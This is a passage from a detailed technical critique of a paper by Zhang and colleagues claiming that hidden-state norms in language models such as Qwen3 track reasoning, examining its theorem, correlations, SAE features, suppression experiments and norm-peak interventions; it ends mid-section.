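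Under its assumptions, the theorem therefore lets a researcher infer a larger norm from reasoning, but not the reverse. To infer reasoning from a larger norm, a researcher would also have to show that nothing else had increased it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix, but not in their lay summary, that a token can have a large norm for reasons unrelated to the selected features, such as the way attention routes information.

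The assumption about the right angle also comes close to assuming the conclusion. Because N is close to B, R is essentially T − N, and its angle to N follows from the lengths of the three vectors:

cos(N, R) = (‖T‖² − ‖N‖² − ‖R‖²) / (2 ‖N‖ ‖R‖)

If T and N had the same length, the cosine would be −‖R‖ / (2‖N‖), or −0.31 with the measured lengths. The cosine can be near zero only if T is longer than N by about the amount the theorem predicts. The measured cosine of 0.057 therefore adds little to the observation that thinking responses have a longer average state. Zhang and colleagues write that a split into nearly perpendicular parts always exists, but fixing N as the base leaves only one possible split.

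The angle also changes with depth. At layer 5 the cosine is 0.3144, much higher than in the late layers. If B and R had lengths of 186.1 and 116.9, 2 B · R would be about as large as ‖R‖², and about half of the increase in squared norm would come from R pointing partly in the same direction as B. The same amount of reasoning activity would produce a larger norm difference in an early layer than in a late one, so norm differences aren't comparable across layers even in theory.

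The check on the reasoning features has a similar weakness. The decoder is linear apart from any offset, which cancels in a difference, so summing Δzᵢdᵢ over all features gives exactly the reconstructed T minus the reconstructed N. If the SAE reconstructs this difference well, the sum will be close to R, whatever R represents. Keeping only the features with the largest Δzᵢ preserves much of that sum. One would therefore expect a cosine of 0.95 even if the comparison were between French and English.

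In this check, the top five features alone reach a cosine of 0.87 with R, so they capture the direction of most of the difference. R may therefore be quite simple, perhaps a signal that the model is inside a chain of thought, present on most of its tokens regardless of how much reasoning each one needs. A researcher could test this by giving the model thinking responses filled with text that needs no reasoning and checking whether R remains.

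The theorem still shows that if reasoning adds a large component to the average hidden state, at nearly a right angle to everything else, the norm of that average must increase. A small component would be hard to detect from the norm, because the squares of perpendicular lengths add, not the lengths themselves. At an exact right angle, a component of length 116.9 raises a norm of 186.1 by 18 per cent, but one of length 20 raises it by only 0.6 per cent. A model could do a good deal of reasoning in a component that small without visibly changing the norm.

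### The argument from cross-entropy

Zhang and colleagues offer a further argument based on how models learn, starting with image classifiers. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that a trained classifier gives hidden states with higher norms to images like those in its training data than to unfamiliar ones, even when weight decay reduces norms overall. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to cross-entropy, the training loss that penalises a model for assigning a low probability to the correct answer. A classifier can reduce this loss by aligning its hidden state with the correct class and making the state longer, which increases that class's lead over the others.

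Language models train on cross-entropy too, with the next token as the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues give the gradient of the loss with respect to the last hidden state as

Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ) eⱼ, summed over all tokens j in the vocabulary

Here pⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to token j, yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, and eⱼ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the weight on that token's row is −0.1, and if it gives a probability of 0.1, the weight is −0.9. Tokens that are hard to predict therefore cause larger corrections. The argument is that connectives and intermediate conclusions are hard to predict, so they receive large corrections throughout training, and that these corrections make their hidden states longer. The norm would then reflect the corrections accumulated during training.

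The formula leaves out the final normalisation, though. It is the gradient with respect to the rescaled state that enters the unembedding, and the gradient with respect to h itself is different. Since doubling h doesn't change the prediction, it doesn't change the loss. The loss is flat along h, so the gradient has no component in that direction:

h · (gradient of the loss with respect to h) = 0

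*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes this effect as a problem for interpretability methods that use gradients to estimate what a change would do.

A small example shows what a correction does instead. Let h be (3, 4), and let the vocabulary have two tokens, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). RMSNorm turns h into (0.85, 1.13), which gives the tokens probabilities of 0.43 and 0.57. If the first token is correct, the formula above yields (−0.57, 0.57), which has a component along h. Accounting for the normalisation changes the gradient to (−0.181, 0.136), which is perpendicular to h. Subtracting this gradient from h gives (3.181, 3.864). This turns the state towards the correct token but raises its norm only from 5 to 5.005.

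That tiny increase occurs because any step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer. Such steps could add up if training adjusted hidden states directly, but training adjusts the weights, and the model recomputes each hidden state from them. A weight change that improves one prediction can lengthen or shorten the states of many tokens. Training may therefore well leave longer states on difficult tokens indirectly, but the cross-entropy formula gives no reason to expect this.

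The idea of sustained pressure also has a problem at the places that matter most for reasoning. Suppose an argument can continue equally well with "but" or "so", and the model correctly gives each a probability of one half. The gradient favours whichever word appears in the text at the expense of the other, so the corrections cancel on average. Large corrections persist in one direction only where the model's probabilities are wrong in a way that training can still improve, not where the next word is uncertain because several continuations are reasonable.

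Removing the normalisation provides a rough test, because the length of the last hidden state then affects the prediction. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaced it in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number and trained the models for a few hundred more steps. The norms became more even, whereas they might have become more uneven if training with cross-entropy led models to use length to separate important tokens from others. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm rose from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, but in the altered model it stayed between about 300 and 500 at every layer. The extra training included a penalty on uneven norms, though the same change occurred without it. This is weak evidence against the argument, since the extra training was short and the blocks themselves work badly with inputs of very different lengths.

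The comparison with image classifiers also has problems. In that work, a high norm indicates a familiar input. Zhang and colleagues conclude that high norms mark tokens that are easy for the model, were once hard to learn, or are critical to reasoning. Under their argument, a researcher can't tell from a token's high norm which kind it is. The pattern also doesn't hold for all vision models. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found some that violate the basic assumptions of norm-based detection, and suggests that such methods may need special training.

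Zhang and colleagues also write that critical tokens need sharper separation between logits and that this produces larger norms. In language models with a final normalisation, however, entropy neurons increase the norm, and this makes the model less confident. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), an early study of these neurons, also found one with the opposite effect, and some cases where activating an entropy neuron made the model more confident.

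The cross-entropy argument supports only the suggestion that a token's norm may depend on how hard the next token is to predict. For the last layer, entropy neurons are a better-supported explanation of this than accumulated corrections. They would give a token's hidden state a larger norm when several words could plausibly follow, whether the uncertainty came from a step in a proof or from the next name in a list.

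## Do norms rise where reasoning features are active?

Norms and reasoning features could vary together even though the theorem does not guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the two signals across layers, across tokens, and between thinking and non-thinking responses. The correlation across layers is strong, but any two quantities that both grow with depth would correlate this way. The correlation between norms and output uncertainty is weaker but harder to attribute to depth.

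### Correlations across layers

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the values of two quantities with their ranks and compares the order. It is 1 if the quantities always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Zhang and colleagues correlated the norm at each layer with the activation of that layer's reasoning features. They did the same with three rival measures:

- **Hidden entropy** treats the coordinates of the hidden state as scores, converts them to probabilities and measures how evenly these are spread.
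- **Layer output entropy** applies the unembedding matrix to a layer's hidden state and measures how uncertain the resulting prediction is.
- **Attention entropy** measures how widely the attention heads spread their weight over the available tokens.

| Correlation with reasoning features | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Hidden entropy | −0.42 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.70 |
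| Layer output entropy | −0.62 | −0.65 | −0.70 | −0.72 |
| Attention entropy | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.53 | 0.02 |

In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues summarise the rival measures' correlations as "all negative", although the one for attention entropy in Llama3-8B is slightly positive. A negative correlation can be as informative as a positive one, and layer output entropy's correlation of −0.72 in Llama3-8B is not much weaker than the norm's 0.84.

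Two of the rival measures, hidden entropy and layer output entropy, also depend on the norm. Their formulas contain no normalisation step, so lengthening a hidden state makes the probabilities more uneven. For example, the state (1, 2) gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 and an entropy of 0.58. The state (10, 20) points in the same direction, but nearly all the probability goes to the second coordinate and the entropy is almost zero. If norms grow with depth, both entropies will tend to fall, so their negative correlations may largely reflect the growth of the norm.

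### What depth alone would produce

Here is an invented model with five layers:

| Layer | Norm | Activation of reasoning features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 70 | 3 |
| 4 | 110 | 5 |
| 5 | 240 | 12 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers. The norms have ranks 1 to 5 and the activations have ranks 2, 1, 3, 4 and 5. Only the first two layers differ, each by one rank, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The layer number also has ranks 1 to 5, so it predicts the activations exactly as well as the norm does. Nobody would conclude that the number 5 measures reasoning.

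The same holds whenever the norm rises at every layer, because ranking the layers by norm then gives the layer numbers. Real norms may dip at some layers, but they grow with depth on ordinary text too. The layer number is therefore the obvious baseline for the correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 in the table, but Zhang and colleagues do not report its correlation.

They also point out that the two curves have a similar shape: both stay fairly low, then rise sharply in the last quarter. Rank correlation does not measure shape, so the coefficients are not evidence for this similarity. Steady percentage growth can also look like a late surge. If a norm grows by 4.5 per cent per layer over 48 layers, as in GPT2-XL, 47 per cent of the total increase falls in the last 12 layers. Plotting the norms on a logarithmic scale would show whether the growth rate itself changes there.

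A better test would compare tokens within the same layer, where depth is constant. The result could be quite different, as another invented example shows:

| Layer | Norms of three tokens | Activations on the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50, 52, 54 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 20 | 90, 93, 96 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 30 | 200, 206, 212 | 12, 11, 10 |

The rank correlation between norm and the strength of reasoning features is 0.8 across all nine tokens but −1 within each layer, so the token with the highest norm in a layer has the weakest reasoning features. Anyone using norms to find the tokens where a model reasons needs the within-layer correlation, which Zhang and colleagues do not report.

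*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) deals with the same problem in research on steering. It compares how well steering works with how clearly the hidden states separate two classes of text, treating each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. To control for depth, it subtracts each layer's average from both quantities and correlates what remains. For a Spearman correlation, it converts the values to ranks before subtracting. This method requires several observations per layer, because subtracting the average from a single value leaves zero. To use it, Zhang and colleagues would need separate norms and activations for each question or token, rather than one average of each per layer.

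*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested whether a score computed at each layer predicts the effect of steering there. The rank correlation was 0.78, and the linear correlation after controlling for layer number was 0.51 over 130 observations, so the relationship is not just a shared linear trend. But this control would be too weak for norms and reasoning features, because both rise more steeply near the final layers, and removing a linear trend would leave that shared curve in the data.

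The same study also shuffled the steering effects among layers 10,000 times and never obtained a correlation as high as the original. But shuffling destroys any trend with depth, so two unrelated quantities that both rise with depth would also pass this test. The study relies on the layer control to address this.

### Why activations grow with the norm

An SAE computes its activations from the same hidden state whose norm is measured, so the two signals are not independent. Reconstructing a state with a larger norm generally requires larger activations. *normalizing sparse autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that with a standard SAE on GPT-2, layers with larger norms tended to have more active features, although the trend was rough. The number of active features per token ranged from tens in some layers to hundreds in others. A modified SAE, which limited each activation to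 between 0 and 1 and adjusted the sparsity penalty to each layer's norms, showed no significant trend.

Zhang and colleagues' SAE equations do not rescale the hidden states. Their layer plots show the ratio of thinking to non-thinking activation, which removes much of the effect of depth, but Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their correlations use this ratio or the activations themselves.

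Because of the encoder's offset, even the ratio can change when only the hidden state's length changes. Suppose the reading along a feature's direction is 10 on a non-thinking token and the offset is −8, so the activation is 2. If the hidden state on a thinking token points the same way but is 20 per cent longer, the reading is 12 and the activation is 4, which gives a ratio of 2.

Comparing the norm with other features would help show whether it tracks reasoning features more closely than the rest. Since the norm reflects the activity of all features, it should also correlate with many that have nothing to do with reasoning. If features for legal vocabulary had a correlation of 0.85 with the norm across layers, the same figure for reasoning features would be weak evidence of a specific link to reasoning. The correlation table in *The Tell-Tale Norm* compares the norm with rival measures,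 but it does not compare reasoning features with other features.

### Norms and the uncertainty of the output

Zhang and colleagues use the entropy of the model's final output as another sign of reasoning. They cite research in which high-entropy tokens often marked steps where several continuations were plausible. For the last quarter of the layers, the correlations with final entropy were:

| Correlation with final output entropy | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-8B |
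|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Hidden entropy | −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.32 |
| Layer output entropy | −0.23 | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Attention entropy | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Shared depth is unlikely to explain the correlation between norm and final entropy. A token has the same final entropy whichever layer supplies the norm, so the correlation must come from differences between tokens or between responses. This is probably the paper's best evidence that norms carry information about what the model is doing at a particular point in the text.

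Larger norms may reflect uncertainty, whether or not the model is reasoning. Entropy neurons lower the model's confidence by lengthening the last hidden state, which would make norms and entropy rise together. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found features that match this mechanism in Gemma-2-2B. They studied dense SAE features, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens. The activation of one pair near the output correlated strongly with output entropy. Removing the pair's contribution lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers held the scale of the final normalisation constant. They had not selected these features for reasoning, and Gemma-2-2B was not specially trained to reason.

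Entropy neurons may not explain the whole correlation. Stolfo and colleagues concentrated on neurons in the last layer, which cannot affect the norm in earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues combine the last quarter of the layers (nine in Qwen3-8B) into a single number, which doesn't show how the correlation varies across them. Entropy neurons would be enough to explain a correlation confined to the last layer, but if it were equally strong at layer 28, something else would have to link the norm to the coming uncertainty.

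The negative correlations for layer output entropy are surprising, because at the last layer this measure should equal final output entropy, giving a correlation of 1. The missing normalisation is the most likely cause, since without it the measure falls as the norm rises. With normalisation, layer output entropy might predict final entropy better than the norm does.

### Thinking and non-thinking responses

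Zhang and colleagues also compared norms between the two kinds of response. When they tracked the norm token by token at layer 34 of Qwen3-8B, it was consistently higher in thinking responses. In Qwen3-4B, the average norm was higher in thinking responses throughout the layers. The gap grew towards later layers and later tokens. They plot the gap but don't give its average size.

If two responses differ in norm at the same layer, the difference could come from length, vocabulary or uncertainty, but not from depth. Comparing late tokens is especially difficult because most direct answers are short, so the only ones that reach token 1,000 are unusually long. Hidden states also contain information about position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found dense features that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text.

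To control for length, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) sorted responses into five groups by word count and compared thinking responses with other responses within each group. Length explained part of the difference in behaviour, especially among the shortest responses. In the other four groups, thinking responses still contained more self-correction, hypothesis testing and admissions of uncertainty. The study measured behaviour in the text, not norms, but its results suggest that matching responses by length would still leave large differences in wording.

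A norm gap also does not necessarily mean that the features are more active overall. Cheng and colleagues used a separate SAE for each mode and measured an average activation of about 9.0 for thinking responses and 11.7 for non-thinking responses. The highest activations were about 75 for thinking and 60 for non-thinking. The two dictionaries are not directly comparable, but the figures illustrate that average activation can be lower even when the peak is higher.

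A hidden state's norm depends more on large feature activations than on small ones, because squaring gives large values more weight. If the feature directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the activations (8, 0, 0, 0) give a norm of 8, while (3, 3, 3, 3) give a norm of 6 despite a larger sum. The hidden states in a thinking response could therefore have larger norms because activity is concentrated in fewer features.

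Some researchers avoid thinking responses for this reason. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) switched off thinking in Qwen3-14B because the style of written reasoning could alter the geometry of the hidden states. It read the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It still concluded that probes that seemed to detect a mode of reasoning were detecting the format of the task.

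### Which words have high norms

To compare the signals at individual tokens, Zhang and colleagues made word clouds of high-norm tokens to match those for the reasoning features of Qwen3-8B. The words below are among those they list:

| Layer | Words with active reasoning features | Words with high norms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | polynomial, quadratic, vector, find, check | can, may, might, should, still |
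| 30 | but, so, thus, if, given | if, then, so, but, not |

Zhang and colleagues see the same shift from content to control in both signals. The list of high-norm words and the list of words that activate the features overlap at layer 30. They have little in common at layer 20, where many high-norm words are already modal verbs and adverbs, while the features respond more to mathematical terms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the lists differ and describe the norm as a coarser signal, but they do not calculate the overlap.

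In the 80-layer R1-distilled Llama-70B, the mix of high-norm tokens changes very late. Around layer 75, they are mostly mathematical symbols and fragments of notation. At layer 79, connectives such as "if" and "but" become prominent.

The size of a word in these clouds depends on its total score over all occurrences, which favours common words. If "but" occurs 40 times with a norm of 200, its total is 8,000. If "contradiction" occurs twice with a norm of 500, its total is 1,000. Limiting the cloud to high-norm tokens reduces this effect but does not remove it. Average norms per word, listed with the number of occurrences, would show more clearly which words have high norms.

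Zhang and colleagues also marked the tokens with the highest norms in five responses, at the last layer of Qwen3-8B. These included "therefore", "recall" and "check", but also words specific to the problem, such as "array" and "program". Zhang and colleagues conclude that high norms occur at the decision points of each argument instead of on a fixed list of words. That would be an advantage over a word list, but five examples are too few to show how often high norms miss important steps or mark unimportant ones.

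The shift from topic words to connectives might also appear in ordinary text, where it could be part of a general progression across layers. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense features in Gemma-2-2B relate to structure in early layers, meaning in middle layers, and the coming output in the last layers. They also found dense features that distinguish parts of speech.

### Other SAE settings and mutual information

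Zhang and colleagues varied the settings for Qwen3-4B to check whether their results depended on one SAE. They halved the dictionary size and the training time, multiplied the sparsity penalty by five, selected features by ratio instead of difference, and kept only the top 40 features. They report that norms still rose in the late layers under every setting.

That result was certain in advance because the norm comes from the language model, and changing an SAE that only observes the model cannot affect it. A more useful check would test whether the activity of the selected features, and its correlation with the norm, stays the same when the SAE changes.

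Zhang and colleagues also compared norms with mutual information and information gain, two measures that earlier researchers had used to find important reasoning tokens. Mutual information measures how much a token's hidden state reveals about the correct answer. Major norm peaks lined up with peaks in these measures at important steps. This comparison is valuable because neither measure depends on SAE features, but the paper shows the match in plotted examples and gives no correlation coefficient.

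Some norm peaks coincided with negative information gain, which the paper suggests may reflect exploration or trial and error. Reasoning does include such steps, but if both positive and negative values count as evidence for the norm, the comparison can hardly fail to support it. A stricter test would fix a rule for matching peaks beforehand and compare the number of matches with the number expected for randomly placed peaks.

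### Holding the text constant

The most direct way to separate thinking from its wording is to give the model the same words in thinking and non-thinking modes. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) uses two versions of a Qwen3 prompt that differ only in the tokens that select the mode, so researchers can place the same response after either one and read the hidden states at each layer.

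If the norm gap disappeared when the words were identical, wording or length would be the likely cause. If the gap remained, the mode itself would affect the norm, though perhaps only through a constant signal that marks thinking mode. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model would be processing a finished response rather than generating one.

Researchers would need to compare responses that the model generates itself with equally long text that requires little reasoning, such as a story or a description. Within each layer, they could match tokens by word, position and output entropy to test whether norms still rise where reasoning features are active. No published study appears to have combined these controls to study how norms relate to reasoning features.

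## Interventions on high-norm hidden states

Correlations can't show whether a model uses its high-norm states, so Zhang and colleagues also ran interventions. They shrank these states during generation and measured the loss of accuracy, and they used high norms to decide where to give the model extra computation. In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, they count these interventions as proof that the norm is "a faithful indicator" of reasoning. The experiments show that changing high-norm states changes accuracy, often by a lot, but the controls can't establish that these states serve reasoning in particular.

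### Shrinking high-norm states

For each layer in the last quarter of the model, Zhang and colleagues set a norm threshold and multiplied every hidden state above it by 0.1, which they call suppression. As a control, they multiplied the same share of randomly chosen states by 0.1. The share ranged from 0.5 to 10 per cent of the tokens in each layer, and every result is an average of eight runs. The table gives percentage accuracy when they suppressed 1 per cent of the states.

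| Model | AIME, no change | AIME, high-norm | AIME, random | MMLU-Pro, no change | MMLU-Pro, high-norm | MMLU-Pro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.4 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 55.9 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 71.1 | 50.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.3 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 73.6 | 50.9 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 50.3 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 36.7 | 18.3 | 23.3 | 59.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
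| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 60.8 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 76.6 | 60.4 | 68.4 |

Suppressing high-norm states lowered scores more than suppressing random states in every case. Qwen3-14B lost 36 points on AIME with high-norm suppression and 23 with random suppression. The gap varies a good deal, though. On MMLU-Pro, the R1-distilled Llama-8B lost only 2.5 points with high-norm suppression and 1.2 with random suppression. Zhang and colleagues suggest that interventions affect the Llama models less because their reasoning features become distinct only in the last few layers. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama shows the same pattern and lost 16 points on MMLU-Pro.

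Random suppression also hurt accuracy, reducing Qwen3-1.7B's AIME score by four fifths even though it affected only 1 per cent of the states in each layer. The random tokens are chosen separately for each layer, so suppression affects more than 1 per cent of tokens overall. Qwen3-8B has nine layers in its last quarter, so 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6 per cent of its tokens have at least one suppressed state.

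The published tables contain some apparent errors. In Qwen3-32B, random suppression at 0.5 per cent seems to raise accuracy on GPQA from 64.4 to 83.9 per cent and lower it on GSM8K from 96.4 to 85.4 per cent. The rows for random suppression make sense if somebody entered the benchmarks in alphabetical order, in which case GPQA stays at 64.4 and GSM8K at 96.4. This correction favours Zhang and colleagues, because random suppression at 1 per cent then does less harm than high-norm suppression on both school arithmetic benchmarks, instead of more. AIME comes first and MMLU-Pro last in either order, so the table above isn't affected.

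The high-norm results on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B are identical to two decimal places at 1, 5 and 10 per cent (50.87, 24.76 and 9.22). Two models are very unlikely to get the same score three times on a test of about 12,000 questions, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The paper doesn't indicate which is the original.

The table above omits Qwen3-4B because its AIME baseline of 72.83 also looks wrong. For most models, the AIME baseline is the average of their AIME 2024 and 2025 scores, which would be about 58 for Qwen3-4B. The 72.83 is Qwen3-1.7B's score on BBH, a collection of difficult logic and language tasks.

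### What multiplying by 0.1 does

Suppressing a hidden state to a tenth of its norm barely changes the next block's input, because that block receives a rescaled copy of the state. Suppression after the last layer should have no effect, since the final normalisation undoes it.

Suppressing a hidden state's norm increases the relative weight of everything that later blocks add. If a state has length 100 and the next block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the state turns by about 6 degrees. If suppression first reduces the state to length 10 and the block adds the same vector, the state turns by 45 degrees.

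The effect grows over several layers. If the remaining blocks together add a vector of length 30 at right angles, the original content normally makes up 96 per cent of the final state's length, but only 32 per cent with suppression. The last layer then makes its prediction from a state in which the late additions outweigh everything the model had computed before.

The experiment therefore increases the late layers' influence relative to what earlier layers wrote into the residual stream, rather than switching the late layers off. The loss of accuracy shows that the model's accuracy depends on having this earlier content in roughly its usual proportion, which would be true wherever the reasoning took place. To test whether the late layers do the reasoning, researchers would have to remove what those layers add and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

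### Other explanations for the damage

Suppressing high-norm hidden states still hurt performance more than suppressing randomly chosen ones. Both conditions used the same scaling, so the difference must come from which tokens the threshold selects, and these tokens could matter for reasons unrelated to reasoning.

Some of the suppressed hidden states may carry massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these values stay largely constant whatever the input and act as indispensable bias terms. If the suppression covers the prompt as well as the response, it will almost always select the first token. In Qwen3-8B, the last two MLPs normally cancel that token's extreme values. Suppose they cancel a value of 1,000 by adding −1,000. They respond to the hidden state's direction rather than its norm, so if suppression reduced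 the value to 100, they would still add about −1,000, leaving about −900 instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded tokens with massive activations.

Uncertainty about the next token could also explain the difference. A moderate distortion of the state leaves the model's choice unchanged when the top candidate leads the runner-up by 10 logits, but may produce a different word or a meaningless fragment when the lead is only 0.5. Norms correlate with output entropy in these models, so high-norm suppression should fall on uncertain positions more often than random suppression does, since most randomly chosen tokens are easy to predict. A fair control would suppress tokens with the same output entropy but ordinary norms.

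Much of the damage appears to be a general loss of fluency. High-norm suppression at 1 per cent reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy on GPQA from 58.8 to 11.4 per cent, well below the level of guessing, and suppression at 5 per cent reduced it to zero. The model must therefore often have failed to give a usable answer, even though Zhang and colleagues had relaxed their rules for extracting answers in this experiment. Random suppression at 5 per cent had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 5.6 per cent.

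The paper's worked example is consistent with this. Three friends share some money. Alice gets a third, Bob gets a quarter of the remainder, and Carol gets the last 60 dollars. With 271 of 2,048 tokens suppressed at random, the model's text was full of foreign words and broken symbols, but it reached the correct total of 120 dollars. With 91 high-norm tokens suppressed, it wrote Alice's share and then produced only fragments and a column of dollar signs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the suppressed tokens are pivot points of the reasoning. But the model had stopped writing sentences, which would also ruin text that requires little reasoning, such as a recipe or a letter.

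The results can't distinguish damage to reasoning from damage to writing, because all six benchmarks require worked answers. The experiment includes no task that needs fluent text but little reasoning, such as copying a passage or continuing a story. Differences in response length also make the results harder to interpret. An AIME solution can run to thousands of tokens, so at the same suppression rate it contains many more suppressed states than a short arithmetic answer, and any one of them can derail the solution.

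### Detecting norm peaks during generation

Zhang and colleagues also tried to improve reasoning by acting on high-norm states. For this they needed a rule that works while the model is still writing. They compare each token's norm with the other norms at the same layer of the same response, using a standard definition of an outlier that the statistician John Tukey proposed in 1977. A token is a norm peak if

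norm ≥ Q3 + τ · (Q3 − Q1)

A quarter of the norms lie below Q1 and a quarter lie above Q3. The factor τ is usually 1.5. For example, if nine tokens have the norms 190, 195, 200, 205, 210, 215, 220, 225 and 255, Q1 is 200 and Q3 is 220. The threshold is 220 + 1.5 × 20 = 250, so only the token with norm 255 is a peak. During generation, the procedure updates its estimates of Q1 and Q3 with every new token, because the norms of later tokens haven't been computed yet.

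The threshold adapts to each model and layer, which avoids comparing norms across depths. But it finds peaks in almost any text. If norms followed a bell curve and were unrelated to the content, about 35 of every 10,000 tokens would still count as peaks at τ = 1.5.

Zhang and colleagues used norms in three ways: to repeat a layer where the norm peaks, to add an earlier high-norm state to the current one, and to choose among finished responses. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B as percentages.

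| Benchmark | No intervention | Repeated layer | Added state | Chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 95.5 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| BBH | 84.8 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.9 | 71.7 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 28.8 | 25.2 | 25.2 | 26.8 |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 68.2 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 67.8 |
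| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.1 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 44.3 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to three more problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues report it as 16.7 per cent because they divide by the original score. Their headline figures of 4.51 per cent overall and 9.13 per cent on hard tasks are also relative. The overall pattern is still unlikely to be due to chance. Repeating layers raised AIME 2024 scores by between 3 and 10 points in all seven of their main models, and a gain of almost 4 points on the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro is far larger than the variation between runs.

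### Repeating a layer at a peak

When a token's norm is a peak at some layer, the method sends the state through that layer again before passing it on:

h⁽⁰⁾ = h, h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = layer(h⁽ᵏ⁾)

The procedure stops when the state hardly changes any more or when it reaches a maximum number of repetitions. Zhang and colleagues compare this to pondering and hope that the state will settle, but they measured the norm at layer 25 of Qwen3-1.7B and found that it grows rapidly with each repetition. They judge three repetitions relatively safe and expect a fourth to produce norms larger than any the model normally has. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 60.0 per cent without any intervention, 66.7 per cent with one repetition and 36.7 per cent with eight.

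The choice of threshold had a less expected effect:

| Threshold for a peak | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.5 | 36.7 | 80.6 | 39.9 |
| τ = 1.5 | 70.0 | 95.5 | 71.7 |
| τ = 3 | 70.8 | 95.6 | 72.7 |
| τ = 6 | 69.2 | 96.3 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, at the average norm on MMLU-Pro | 23.3 | 95.4 | 69.6 |

If norms followed a normal distribution, τ = 0.5 would select about 9 per cent of tokens, τ = 1.5 about 0.35 per cent and τ = 3 about one in a million. Real norms have more outliers, but the number of peaks should still drop steeply as τ rises. The gain barely changed with τ. Either a few extreme states produce nearly all of the gain, and those are the states most likely to carry massive activations, or the gain has little to do with how many peaks receive extra computation. Counting the peaks and listing the tokens at each setting would help determine which is right.

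Zhang and colleagues take the fixed threshold's poor results as evidence that the threshold must adapt to each response. However, an average is normally much lower than an outlier threshold, so the fixed rule may simply have intervened too often. This explanation doesn't fit all the figures. About half of the tokens in MMLU-Pro responses should exceed the average, yet accuracy there was slightly above the baseline, while accuracy with the supposedly stricter τ = 0.5 was very poor. Perhaps a few massive activations raised the average above most ordinary norms.

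The method adds very little computation. If 1 per cent of tokens are peaks in each of the last nine layers of Qwen3-8B, and the model repeats the layer three times for each peak, the average token passes through 36.27 layers instead of 36. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) repeated a block of nine layers in the same model for every token. This increased the computation per token by 25 per cent, but they found no significant gain. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 76.0 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500. The gains in *The Tell-Tale Norm* therefore probably don't come from the amount of extra computation. They would have to depend on where it is added, or on some side effect of disturbing a few states.

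Other work on repeating layers gives little reason to expect much from the form of repetition that Zhang and colleagues chose. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) repeated a block of four middle layers during inference. This made models that had gained their depth gradually during training up to twice as accurate on a copying task, but rarely helped an ordinarily trained model. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also repeats a range of layers without retraining the model, and interpolates between states to keep the process stable.

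*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) provides the closest comparison, using models trained to repeat some of their layers. Repeating layers 9 to 17 as a block raised accuracy on problems with longer reasoning by 8.7 points. Repeating each layer on its own, as Zhang and colleagues do, raised it by only 0.8 to 1.7 points in eight variants. The single-layer method moved the hidden states further than the block did, so a large change in a state doesn't indicate useful computation. These results make it less clear that a second pass through one layer deepens the reasoning, but they don't refute the gains in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, because the loops were trained, ran in a different kind of model, and didn't target particular tokens.

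### Adding an earlier high-norm state

For steering, the method stores the states with the highest norms so far. It then finds the stored state h* that points most nearly in the same direction as the current state h, and adds a multiple of it:

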